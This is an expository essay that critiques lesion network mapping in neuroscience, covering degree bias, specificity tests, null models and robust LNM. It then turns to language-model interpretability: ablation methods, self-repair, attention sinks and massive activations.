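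The trace was 0.97 for schizophrenia, 0.70 for neglect (a loss of awareness of one side of space), 0.59 for a disturbed sense of agency, and only 0.12 for amnesia. The schizophrenia map came from places where patients' cortex deviated from the norm, not from lesions. Van den Heuvel and colleagues applied the method to similar data for six psychiatric conditions and for healthy people, and the healthy people's map looked like the patients' maps. Such deviations are spread over much of the cortex, so adding up the rows for those places comes close to adding up the whole matrix. By contrast, about half of the amnesia lesions were in the thalamus. The amnesia map had little to do with degree and reflected the rows of the regions the lesions had damaged.

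Random lesions are a more direct test. If a symptom's map depends on where its lesions are, moving the lesions should change the map. Van den Heuvel and colleagues tested this with lesions that disturb the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own movements. They shuffled the lesions in two ways, 1,000 times each.

| What the researchers changed | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
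| Rotated the lesions to other parts of the brain | 0.75 (median) |
| Placed the lesions completely at random | 0.84 (median) |
| Scrambled the connectome but kept each region's degree | 0.75 |

The bottom row of the table is particularly damaging because scrambling removes the information about which regions are connected to which, and the map still came out much the same. So most of what appeared to be a network for agency didn't depend on agency, or even on the brain's actual pattern of connections. But the correlations are below 1, and the differences between the original map and the random ones could still contain something specific to the symptom. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who wasn't involved in the study, likewise says in The Transmitter that the published maps look very similar but are not identical.

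Van den Heuvel and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that basic properties of C account for nearly everything in the maps. They used nine properties: the degree of cortical and subcortical regions, four modules, and three gradients, which are broad axes along which regions' connections change gradually. Together these explained 93% of the variance in maps for which lesion data were available, and 79% in symptom-weighted maps. They considered the rest small enough to be noise and concluded that the published maps contain no substantive information beyond these unspecific properties.

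The 93% figure doesn't justify so strong a conclusion. Two maps can consist almost entirely of the same nine patterns and still differ, because they mix them in different proportions. If a map for a visual deficit consisted mainly of the visual module, those patterns would explain it well, but the map would still contain accurate information about the deficit. The result does make it doubtful that LNM can find circuits much finer than these broad patterns. Many of its users hope it can, because they want to know where to aim a magnetic coil or an electrode.

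### Whether specificity tests solve the problem

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox responded in February 2026 with a preprint, *The methodological foundations of lesion network mapping remain sound*. Siddiqi is a psychiatrist at Harvard who has co-authored more than 30 papers using LNM. Askham reports that Siddiqi and Fox re-analysed their own data with help from neuroimaging statisticians, and that the results seemed to support the method. Siddiqi mainly objects that van den Heuvel and colleagues left out specificity tests, which his own group uses to deal with the overlap between maps.

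In a specificity test, researchers compare maps of lesions that cause a symptom with maps of lesions that don't, usually from patients with other disorders. They keep a voxel in the network only if it is more strongly connected to the lesions that cause the symptom. Van den Heuvel told Askham that further testing can't fix the underlying problem that every network comes from the same connectome.

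The *Nature Neuroscience* article did discuss these tests, so the charge that it left them out is too strong, though the formula for LNM describes the map before any such test. Van den Heuvel and colleagues argue that the tests add little, because a large mixture of control lesions produces a map of degree. The specificity test then only compares the symptom's map with degree, whereas the earlier test compared it with zero. Siddiqi and Fox have the stronger argument here, because the comparison with degree is the one we need. In the two-term formula, evenly spread control lesions contribute only the first term, so subtracting their average map removes the part that all disorders share.

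Van den Heuvel and colleagues raise a stronger objection, that the tests are too easy to pass. They simulated about 500,000 lesions with no symptoms attached, grouped them into sets, and applied the usual thresholds. They measured the overlap between lesions with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared volume of two lesions divided by the sum of their volumes. For example, two lesions of 10 cubic centimetres each that share 1.6 cubic centimetres have a Dice coefficient of 0.16. At that overlap, 64% of the sets produced regions that passed both the basic test and the specificity test. The figure was 10% at an overlap of 0.08 and 97% above 0.25.

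Lesions that lie close together do share connections that scattered lesions lack, and the test detects this correctly, so these results aren't false positives in the ordinary sense. But the test can't show why the lesions lie close together. Damage there may cause the symptom, or the lesions may cluster only because strokes follow the arteries, a problem that also affects ordinary lesion-symptom mapping. The value of a specificity test therefore depends on how well its control group is chosen. Boes told The Transmitter that researchers already knew that LNM maps converge on the normal connectome, and that his group corrects for this by using closely matched comparison groups. Another proposed remedy is to use null models, which compare a map with maps from randomly placed lesions. Luca Cocchi, one of van den Heuvel's co-authors, thinks that the method probably can't be saved and that the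 field should start again.

It is hard to tell how many published maps have passed a good specificity test. Marvin Petersen, who uses LNM at University Medical Center Utrecht, told Askham that the statistics have become more rigorous, but that papers didn't always make this explicit. Fox agreed that his group had never published a clear "methodological cookbook", and that readers could easily miss how important the specificity tests are.

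Some newer studies use more than one control. In July 2026, *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* compared the networks of 21 people whose lesions had caused bodily symptoms with the networks of 97 lesions that had caused other problems, and with those of random sites that had the same number of voxels as the real lesions. Both controls correct for the connectome's hubs. The other patients' lesions also correct for where brain damage tends to occur, but only to the extent that the two groups of patients have similar kinds of damage.

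### Whether the shared map means anything

If many LNM maps still look alike after better tests, it might be because many disorders involve the same network. Janine Bijsterbosch, a neuroimaging researcher at Washington University in St. Louis who reviewed the *Nature Neuroscience* article before publication, has taken this possibility seriously. Askham describes a March 2026 preprint in which Bijsterbosch and her colleagues found that symptom-weighted maps for unrelated conditions also converge on a similar pattern. Bijsterbosch thinks the original criticism stands, but that the shared map may be interesting in itself.

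The scanning studies that Crossley and colleagues pooled already gave independent evidence that hubs matter in many disorders. An LNM map can't add much to this evidence, because it would show the hubs whether or not they were involved. When van den Heuvel and colleagues replaced the brain's connectome with randomised matrices and with structured, non-biological ones, the maps followed the main patterns of whichever matrix they used. Symptom weighting removes part of this problem, so Bijsterbosch's result is harder to dismiss, but we would also expect that result if a few patterns dominate C.

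Fox told The Transmitter that for a clinician, the most important test of a brain map is whether it helps patients, and that trials are now testing this. Siddiqi and colleagues recently completed trials that used LNM to choose targets for treating anxiety and depression. Success in such a trial would be valuable, but it wouldn't by itself show that a map is specific. Stimulating a well-connected region might ease many symptoms, just as damaging one can impair many abilities. To show that the target matters, a trial would have to compare it with another target, preferably an equally well-connected one.

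Sophia Frangou, a psychiatrist at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, was less hopeful. She told The Transmitter that targets from LNM will sometimes be right, but only by accident. Van den Heuvel and colleagues want researchers to reassess these targets before using them in place of stimulation sites that have already been shown to work. They give the example of a site at the front of the frontal lobe that LNM suggested for treating addiction. In their analysis, this site mainly reflects the average signal of the healthy people's scans.

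### The earlier dispute over predicting stroke deficits

Alessandro Salvalaggio and colleagues had already questioned LNM in 2020, for a different reason than the *Nature Neuroscience* article. If LNM identifies the networks that a lesion disturbs, it should help to predict what a patient can no longer do. They reported that it predicted stroke patients' deficits significantly less well than the location of the lesion did. It also did worse than estimates of which nerve fibres the lesion had cut, even though these estimates, like LNM, combine the patient's lesion with data from healthy people. Alexander Cohen, Fox and a colleague argued in a 2021 letter that LNM does predict deficits after stroke, and Salvalaggio's group defended its finding in a reply.

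Pini, Salvalaggio and colleagues (2021), in *A novel stroke lesion network mapping approach*, suggested two reasons for the poor predictions. First, LNM maps only regions directly connected to the lesion, so it misses connectional diaschisis, a change in the coupling between two distant regions. This would explain why Siegel and colleagues could predict memory problems from correlations measured in the patients' own brains, while maps based on healthy people predict them poorly. Second, many strokes damage white matter, where the scanner's signal is a quarter to a half weaker than in grey matter and more easily disturbed by breathing and heartbeat. Averaging over the whole lesion therefore combines reliable and unreliable signals.

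Pini and colleagues tried to solve the second problem. They calculated each lesion's connections using only the voxels in it whose activity followed the lesion's main pattern of connectivity. They tried this on 123 people who had had their first stroke about two weeks earlier and had taken tests of language, memory, attention, vision and movement. The new maps matched known brain networks better than the old ones and correlated more strongly with the patients' deficits. But they were no better at predicting a patient's score when the researchers trained a statistical model on all the other patients, repeating this for each patient.

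The drift towards degree can't explain this failure, because it appears when researchers add up the maps of many patients, whereas a prediction uses each patient's map separately. But the formula does show a limit on what LNM can contribute. Since C is the same for everyone, a patient's map contains no information about that patient beyond the outline of the lesion. LNM can only rearrange this information so that a statistical model learns from it more easily, for example by producing similar maps for lesions in different places. Salvalaggio's comparison suggests that cut fibres are a better basis for this than correlated activity.

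Boes told The Transmitter that his laboratory often finds that LNM makes predictions more accurate in new groups of patients. This is compatible with what Salvalaggio and colleagues found, because a measure can predict worse than lesion location when used alone and still improve the prediction when the two are combined. *A clinical neuroimaging platform for rapid, automated lesion detection* (2026) describes a system for predicting how patients will recover from a stroke. The system computes both kinds of map for each patient, one of the fibres that the lesion has probably cut and one of correlated activity.

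## Null models and matched contrasts that correct for hubs

A single threshold for the whole brain favours hubs, so we learn little about the symptom when a hub passes it. Researchers can correct for this with a null model, a set of randomised cases that shows what a method returns when there is no specific effect. Each region then gets its own threshold, based on how it scores when lesions are placed at random.

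In the five-region brain, one disorder came from lesions in regions 1 and 3, and another from lesions in regions 4 and 5. Both maps peaked at region 2. There are only six ways to place two lesions outside region 2, so we can list every map that could have resulted.

| Lesions | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 3** | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
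| **1 and 4** | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **1 and 5** | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **3 and 4** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **3 and 5** | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **4 and 5** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Region 2 always scores between 0.9 and 1.1. The first disorder's score of 1.1 occurs in two of the six cases, and the second disorder's 0.9 is the lowest possible, so neither peak exceeds chance. The other regions always score between 0.1 and 0.3. With a single cut-off of 0.5, region 2 would always be the only one to pass. A score of 0.3 at region 4 is as unusual for that region as 1.1 is for region 2.

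The correction can also be too strict. Suppose a study has 40 lesions, and that a hub counts as connected to 80% of possible lesion sites and an ordinary region to 30%. The usual 75% threshold requires 30 connected lesions for both. If we instead require a count that independently placed random lesions would reach less than once in 10,000 times, the ordinary region needs only 24. But the hub would fail even if all 40 lesions were connected to it, because that would happen by chance slightly more than once in 10,000 times. The test would therefore miss a hub this strong even if it did cause the symptom. This is partly because the test counts each connection as yes or no, which hides differences in strength.

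### What each null model holds fixed

Váša and Mišić (2022), in *Null models in network neuroscience*, describe null models that range from liberal ones, which preserve few properties of the real network, to conservative ones, which preserve many. A result that is significant against a liberal null model may not be significant against a conservative one, so significance means little unless we know which properties the null model preserved.

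| Researchers randomise | They keep | A positive result suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| The positions of the lesions | The connectome, and the number and size of the lesions | The region is more connected to these lesions than to similar lesions elsewhere |
| The positions of the lesions, within modules | The connectome, and the number of lesions in each module | The map contains more than the modules that the lesions hit |
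| Which patients have the symptom | The connectome and every lesion | The region is more connected to lesions that go with the symptom than to the others |
| Which regions are connected | The lesions and each region's degree | The map depends on particular connections as well as on degree |

Moving the lesions at random is the most direct correction for hubs, because the connectome and its hubs stay the same in every randomised case. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* used this kind of null to map places where people with depression had unusually little grey matter. For each patient, the researchers moved these places at random but kept their number, their arrangement, and whether they were in the cortex or below it. They explain that the regions that survived this test are more connected to the real places than to random ones in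 the same connectome. They don't treat the similarity of whole maps as evidence for a circuit specific to depression.

However, randomly placed lesions don't follow the arteries as strokes do. A region might score above this null model only because it is well connected to the places where strokes usually happen. Shuffling the symptom labels avoids the problem, since every lesion stays where it was. *Neuroanatomical correlates of stroke-related dizziness and vertigo* compared stroke patients with and without dizziness and shuffled the labels 5,000 times. This method requires patients who had a lesion without the symptom, so researchers who collect their lesions from published case reports of a symptom have to find those patients elsewhere.

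To rewire a connectome, researchers repeatedly pick two links, such as A–B and C–D, and exchange their ends to make A–D and C–B. Every node keeps the same number of links but connects to different nodes. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) compared artificial neural networks wired like a biological connectome with randomly wired ones. The biological wiring seemed to have an advantage over random networks that matched it only in overall statistics, but the advantage disappeared when the random networks also had the same number of links at each node. The result held for five rewired networks, each trained three times.

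A null model that preserves degree may still be too liberal, because rewiring destroys the network's modules. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) therefore used a second, stricter null for a fruit fly larva's nervous system. Two links could exchange ends only if their source cells belonged to the same class and their target cells belonged to the same class, which preserved the number of links between each pair of the 18 classes. If this null reproduces a property of the real network, the property doesn't depend on exactly which cells from each class are connected.

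For LNM, rewiring is better for diagnosing a problem than for testing individual regions. Van den Heuvel and colleagues learned that the map for the sense of agency depended heavily on degree when they rewired the connectome and still got a similar map. But correlations constrain one another in ways that physical links do not, which was the basis of Power's objection to degree. Rewiring a table of correlations may break these constraints and create a table that no real recordings could produce.

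### Whether a valid null can be built

Van den Heuvel and colleagues tested the 78 maps for which they had lesion data against two null models. The first placed lesions at random, and 70 maps failed even at a lenient 5% significance level, with no correction for the 78,000 comparisons. The second shuffled the lesions' positions but kept the number in each module the same, and 71 maps failed.

They also doubt that a valid null for lesion network mapping (LNM) is possible. Every study uses the same connectome, so only the lesions can be randomised, and random lesions still produce maps dominated by degree. They argue that a valid null should cover a meaningful range of alternative maps.

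This is the weaker of their two arguments. A null model should show what happens when lesions are unrelated to the symptom. If random lesions always give nearly the same map, the null range is narrow, and even a small departure from it is noticeable. In the five-region brain, a score of 1.3 at region 2 would stand out because random lesions never produce more than 1.1. The finding that 70 maps failed is harder to answer, because it suggests that such departures are rare in published work.

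In *Null models for lesion network mapping*, a March 2026 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*, Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash defend the use of robust null models. They accept that LNM maps converge, but think the maps' reproduction of the connectome's modules is biologically meaningful and clinically informative. For example, a clinician may well want to know which module contains most of the lesions behind a symptom.

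In lesion network mapping (LNM), a map's resemblance to a standard module is weak evidence by itself. In simulations by van den Heuvel and colleagues, more than 90% of maps from artificial lesions correlated with one. Only the particular module that a map resembles can tell us about the symptom, and we could often identify that module by counting how many lesions fall in each one. To justify the extra steps of LNM, its maps would have to beat a null model that preserves these counts, and 71 of the 78 maps did not.

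Váša told The Transmitter that null models might isolate the parts specific to a disease, and several groups have since tried this. Cui and colleagues developed their own null model. They also cite five replies from 2026 that argue the original article overstated the similarity between maps. One of these replies, by Petersen's group, recommends permutation tests.

### Robust lesion network mapping

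Cui and colleagues call their method robust LNM. Its first stage replaces the threshold for the whole brain:

1. They make an ordinary LNM map from the real lesions and record, for each voxel, the share of lesions connected to it.
2. They move every lesion to a random place in the brain, keeping its size and shape. A search procedure adjusts the positions until the lesions overlap with one another about as much as the real ones do.
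3. They make a map from the moved lesions in the same way, and repeat the process 10,000 times.
4. At each voxel, they calculate the share of the 10,000 random maps with a higher value than the real map. They keep the voxel only if this share, corrected for the number of voxels, is below 1 in 10,000. In practice, none of the random maps may exceed the real one.

Preserving the overlap matters because van den Heuvel and colleagues showed that lesions with even slight overlap easily pass the usual tests. If the random lesions were more scattered than the real ones, almost any cluster of real lesions would look unusual.

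The final threshold is strict enough for the maps that Cui and colleagues tested, which had voxels 8 millimetres wide. A brain contains roughly 3,600 voxels of that size, so on average fewer than one would pass by chance. Cui and colleagues recommend 2-millimetre voxels for future work. A brain contains 64 times as many of these, so about 20 would pass by chance unless researchers also increased the number of random maps.

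| Data | Number of lesions or sites | Regions that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Visual deficits | 40 | Visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes |
| Amnesia | 43 | Hippocampus, front and back of the cingulate cortex |
| Stuttering | 20 | Putamen |
| Migraine | 11 | None |
| Lesions mixed from ten conditions | 100 | None |
| Synthetic lesions | 100 | None |

The last two rows are reassuring because neither set has a common symptom, yet both had looked well connected to many regions before the test. The mixed set also partly answers the worry about arteries. If typical lesion sites were enough to beat the null, real lesions from ten conditions might have beaten it too. But Cui and colleagues show only one map of each kind, and estimating the method's false positive rate would take many.

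The migraine test could hardly have succeeded with only 11 sites, which were places where studies had found reduced grey matter. A hub connected to 80% of the brain would be connected to all 11 randomly chosen sites about 9% of the time, so even connections to all 11 migraine sites would not have passed the test. An ordinary region connected to 30% of the brain would have needed connections to 10 of the 11. The result means that the published migraine map has no good support, but it doesn't show that migraine has no network.

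The visual deficits were an easy case because most visual field losses come from damage to the visual pathway, so the lesions cluster in the visual system and their map should show that system. Amnesia is a better test because its lesions are more varied and the hippocampus has a well-established role in memory. In the analysis by van den Heuvel and colleagues, amnesia's map also correlated least with degree, while migraine's correlated strongly (0.70). The critics and defenders roughly agree on these two conditions.

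Three successes out of four conditions still seem hard to reconcile with 70 failures out of 78. Cui and colleagues' choice of conditions probably explains part of the difference. They had lesions for ten conditions, but their main text gives no separate maps for four of them, including addiction and neglect, whose published maps strongly resemble degree. The significance level can't explain the difference, since they used a much stricter one. Running the same null on all 78 sets of lesions would show whether amnesia and stuttering are typical.

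### Broad and matched contrasts

Comparison with random lesions can show that a region is unusually well connected to the lesions that cause a symptom. But those lesions may have damaged several abilities at once, and the map doesn't show which one the region is involved in. Researchers try to identify it by comparing the symptom with others.

In a broad contrast, researchers compare the target symptom with a mixture of unrelated ones. Cui and colleagues mention a database used for this purpose, with 1,100 lesions and 26 symptoms, including aphasia, depression and pain. The lesions in such a mixture are spread so widely over the brain that they act much like a set of random lesions. Cui and colleagues suggest that their null model can largely replace this contrast, so researchers wouldn't need to collect a large control group, though only real lesions reflect where brain damage tends to occur.

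Adding a broad contrast after an ordinary threshold corrects only half of the bias, because the contrast can remove a hub that passed the threshold too easily but can't restore an ordinary region that the threshold excluded. For example, *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* first kept only voxels connected to at least 80% of the lesions, then looked among them for regions specific to somatic symptoms.

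In a matched contrast, researchers compare the target with a closely related condition. Brain imaging moved toward such contrasts in the 1990s. Early studies compared a task with rest, so the difference in activity reflected everything the task involved. Later studies compared two similar tasks, such as storing a memory and retrieving one, so that activity from seeing the stimuli and pressing the buttons would cancel out.

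The second stage of robust LNM is a matched contrast. For each condition, Cui and colleagues average the connectivity maps of all the lesions. They then build a shared map from the voxels that passed the first stage and have positive connectivity in every condition. Each voxel's value is the geometric mean of its values across the conditions (for two conditions, the square root of their product). They use regression to scale the shared map to fit each condition's map, then subtract the scaled map from it. To test what remains, they shuffle the condition labels among the lesions 10,000 times, repeating the calculation each time.

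They applied this to anosognosia, in which people are unaware of their own disability. Lesions had left 95 people unaware of a movement problem and 24 others unaware of a visual one. The shared map peaked in the cingulate sulcus, on the inner surface of the hemisphere, in a network that other researchers have linked to awareness of one's own body. Subtracting the shared map left mostly the movement network for the first group and the visual network for the second.

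The two specific maps are plausible but not very surprising. Everyone in the first group was paralysed, so their lesions had to disturb the movement system. Comparing lesions that affect movement with lesions that affect vision would probably show the same two networks in patients who were fully aware of their problems. To study unawareness itself, a better comparison group would be patients with the same paralysis who know they have it.

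In the other example, Cui and colleagues treated the places that were active in healthy people during three kinds of working-memory task as if they were lesions. In these tasks, people see a series of items and judge whether each one matches an item from a few steps earlier. The items were words or sentences in 38 experiments, faces in 14 and locations in 19.

Removing the shared part reduced the correlations between the three maps from 0.71, 0.76 and 0.80 to 0. The procedure itself causes some of that drop, because the final maps contain only voxels more strongly linked to one kind of task than we would expect if the labels were arbitrary, and no voxel can be above the three-task average for all three tasks at once.

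The remaining regions make sense, which is better evidence. The map for verbal tasks included the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area. The map for faces included the fusiform face area, and the map for locations included the upper parietal lobe. Cui and colleagues also compared the maps with typical activity patterns for 1,334 terms in Neurosynth, a database of published imaging results. The best matches were "word", "face" and "spatial", but the correlations were low, at 0.33, 0.19 and 0.13. The last accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

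### What is lost with the shared part

Subtracting what two conditions have in common can remove real biology along with the effect of hubs. In the anosognosia example, it removes the region most likely to be involved in unawareness, the symptom that defines both groups. Cui and colleagues keep this region by reporting the shared map separately, but anyone who looked only at the specific maps would conclude that anosognosia involves only movement and vision.

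Regression causes a less obvious loss in the five-region brain. The average connectivity to region 2 is 0.55 for the first disorder and 0.45 for the second, and every other value in both maps is 0.1. If we skip the requirement to pass the first stage, the shared map is about 0.5 at region 2 and 0.1 elsewhere. Regression can stretch or shrink this map to fit either disorder perfectly, so nothing remains of either disorder's map after we subtract the fit. This also removes the difference between 0.55 and 0.45, which might have been real. Subtracting one disorder's map from the other's would have preserved that difference, and shuffling the labels would have shown whether it was larger than expected by chance.

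A matched contrast is good for finding what distinguishes two symptoms but poor for finding a general-purpose component, because a region that both symptoms depend on will end up in the shared map along with hubs that neither depends on. Comparing the shared map with random lesions helps to separate such a region from those hubs, but a region that is itself a strong hub may be unable to pass this test even though both symptoms depend on it.

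More statistics on the same connectome are unlikely to settle such a case. *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* (Hirabayashi et al., 2026) treats the networks found by lesion network mapping as candidates, because correlations can't show which part of a network causes a symptom or whether a treatment should excite or inhibit that part. The paper proposes changing the activity of the matching regions, cells and pathways in animals while recording behaviour and activity across the whole brain. If researchers also tested several unrelated abilities, they could see whether silencing a hub impairs only the ability they were studying.

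## Parts of a language model that every task depends on

Researchers can directly test how many abilities depend on one part of a language model by switching that part off, which is called ablation, and measuring each ability. They can then switch the part on again. An ablation can remove a single attention head and spare its neighbours, whereas a stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied. Researchers can also measure the intact model, so they don't have to estimate how well it performed before the damage. Repeating the ablation on the same text gives the same result.

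The main drawback of ablation is that it can create internal states that never arise in normal use. Later layers learned to process the vectors that earlier layers usually produce, so their response to other vectors may be poor evidence of how they normally work. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways and so produce misleading evidence for a mechanism.

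Researchers can check whether general disruption explains an intervention's effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) transplanted activity between runs of Gemma 3 to find where the model computes the confidence it states in words. The altered vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, which is within the normal variation between trials. Stronger evidence comes from comparing two neighbouring positions in the text. Transplants at the first position recovered 24.3% of the original confidence, while transplants at the next had no such effect (−1.4%), and general disruption can't explain that difference because both disturbed the vectors about equally.

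### What replaces the missing activity

A researcher who ablates a part of a model has to replace its output with some other value, because later layers still need an input from it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways the replacement can do harm. The first, deletion, removes the information that the part carried about the input, and only this harm measures what the part was contributing. The second, spoofing, inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state that training never covered.

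| Ablation | Replacement | How it can mislead | Damage under optimal ablation, as a share of the damage under this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Zero may be far from any value the part normally takes | 11.1% |
| Mean | The part's average over many inputs | The average may be a value that never occurs | 33.0% |
| Resample | The part's value on another, random input | Later layers receive information about the wrong input | 17.7% |
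| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | The constant may do some of the part's work | 100% |

The percentages are medians over the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For a typical component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from setting the component's output to zero rather than from losing the information in that output.

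Li and Janson define the optimal constant as

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the part set to a, intact model),

where L measures how far the two models' predictions differ, and the average runs over the inputs of the task. They find a* by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent, the method used to train the model itself. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. Resampling, for example, amounts to trying many constants and averaging their damage, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopted the same procedure.

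Optimal ablation can miss general-purpose components. Suppose a component adds the same vector to the residual stream on every input, and nothing in the model works without it. Optimal ablation and mean ablation would both replace the component's output with that same vector, so they would show no damage. Zero ablation would remove the vector, and the model would collapse. Both results are correct, because the component carries no information about the input but the model still depends on it.

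Even one kind of ablation can do different things to different inputs. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show this with pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. If a neuron's activity is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, setting the neuron to a value v gives it a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a),

where m is the midpoint between a and a′. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner statement.

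Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 4, gives a dose of 0 for both. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 for the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 for the false statement, which doubles it. A researcher who averages over both statements might conclude that the neuron hardly matters.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove one part of a model, later parts often change their output, which makes up for some of the loss. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues described this self-repair between the layers of Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda reported in 2024 that part of the effect comes from a rescaling step and part from a small number of neurons. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

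Ahmad and colleagues argue that when a later component appears to compensate for the removal of an earlier one, it isn't repairing anything. Suppose an early component adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, and a later one always subtracts 40% of whatever the early one adds. The final score is 6. If we remove the early component, the score falls to 0, so we measure a loss of 6 even though the component was adding 10. The later component appears to have repaired the other 4 points of damage, but only because it no longer has anything to subtract from.

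To distinguish such a counterweight from a true backup, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose. A backup that switches on when a signal is lost should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. A counterweight should change steadily, along a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is the later part's contribution to the right answer, "own" is the portion that doesn't depend on the early signal, and γ is the slope. A negative γ marks a counterweight, and a positive γ marks a relay, which passes the signal on.

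In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the model's verdict about whether a statement was true or false. Of the 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these acted as counterweights and 16 as relays. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range.

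This is good evidence that much of self-repair is opposition that was already there and that the ablation releases, but it doesn't show that all of it is. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one position in the text, and they chose directions whose output favours or suppresses words such as "true" and "lie". When they turned to the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven acted as counterweights. The other three did not follow a straight line.

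Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of a loss self-repair hides. They also used the IOI task, with the difference between the scores of the right and the wrong name as the outcome. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and split the result as follows:

harm = D − R − B − N.

D is the removed heads' original contribution. R is the effect of some remaining heads lowering the right name's score less than they normally do, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and N is the effect of the final rescaling. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, R, B and N together restored 0.97 points, including 0.51 from B and 0.32 from R.

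Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data. The table shows results for the smallest and the largest after similar damage. For the last column, they held the main responding heads at their normal output so that these heads couldn't compensate.

| Model | Contribution removed | Harm | Harm with the responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
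| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the small model, an ordinary ablation would make the heads look useless or even somewhat harmful, although they had been adding 0.80 points. The large model recovered only about a third of its loss, partly because it had less suppression to lift. Its suppressing heads normally subtracted 0.2 points, compared with 1.1 in the small model.

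Much circuit research uses GPT-2 Small, so it may have underestimated how much individual heads do. The trend comes from one task and from models of up to 12 billion parameters, so the problem may not disappear in today's much larger models. Blocking the large model's responses raised the harm from 0.58 to 1.02, which shows that it was also still compensating.

Self-repair and diaschisis distort a lesion study in opposite directions. Diaschisis makes the damaged region seem to have done more than it did, because intact regions fail along with it, while self-repair makes the removed part seem to have done less, because other parts compensate for its loss. Both can occur in one model. When the early signal weakens, the relays that Ahmad and colleagues found also weaken, even though they are intact, and this is the closest thing in a model to diaschisis. A part can therefore look general-purpose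 because many relays depend on it, or look dispensable on every task because self-repair hides its loss.

### Attention sinks

Some general-purpose components seem to do no work on any task. An attention head spreads its attention over the current token and the earlier ones with a function called softmax. Token i receives the weight

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j),

where s_i is a score for how well the token matches, and the sum runs over all the available tokens. The weights always add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when nothing matches. In many heads it goes to the first token, which every later position can draw on. A token that attracts much attention but carries little meaning is called an attention sink.

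*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits this explanation to Xiao and colleagues, who first described attention sinks in language models in 2023. A proposal from the same year illustrates the explanation by adding 1 to the bottom of the softmax fraction, so the weights no longer have to add up to 1. Three tokens with scores of −5 would each receive a third of the attention under ordinary softmax, but less than 0.7% with the extra 1, and the head would add almost nothing to the stream. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) suggests that sinks may also be useful because they stop information from different tokens from mixing too much.

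Many models begin every text with a special marker, which becomes the sink. Leaving out this marker can make a model much worse, especially on long texts, even though it carries no information about the text. But *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that the heads that attend most to the sink lie in highly redundant parts of the network. The model may therefore need the marker but still work without many of the heads that attend to it.

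A language model doesn't have to depend on a sink. Masked diffusion models, which fill in a text over many passes instead of writing it from left to right, perform almost as well when researchers block their main sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identified the components that produce the sink in GPT-2 and noted that each is missing from some other model that still has sinks. So a component that helps produce a behaviour in one model may not exist in another model with the same behaviour.

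Engineers can also reduce sinks by changing the architecture. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which a gate that lets heads output nothing cut attention to the first token more than ninefold. The paper's own test of the gate, in small models that never learned to close it, was inconclusive. The share of attention going to sinks was 0.316 without the gate and 0.261 with it, but individual runs without the gate ranged from 0.089 to 0.455.

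### Massive activations and super weights

In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations, a handful of entries in the residual stream that can be many thousands of times larger than the typical entry. They appear at particular tokens, often the first, and cause attention to concentrate on those tokens, so they are closely tied to attention sinks. Their values hardly change from one input to another. When Sun and colleagues set a few of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, the model could no longer predict text, but replacing them with their average values had almost no effect. Massive activations therefore behave much like a component that adds the same vector on every input.

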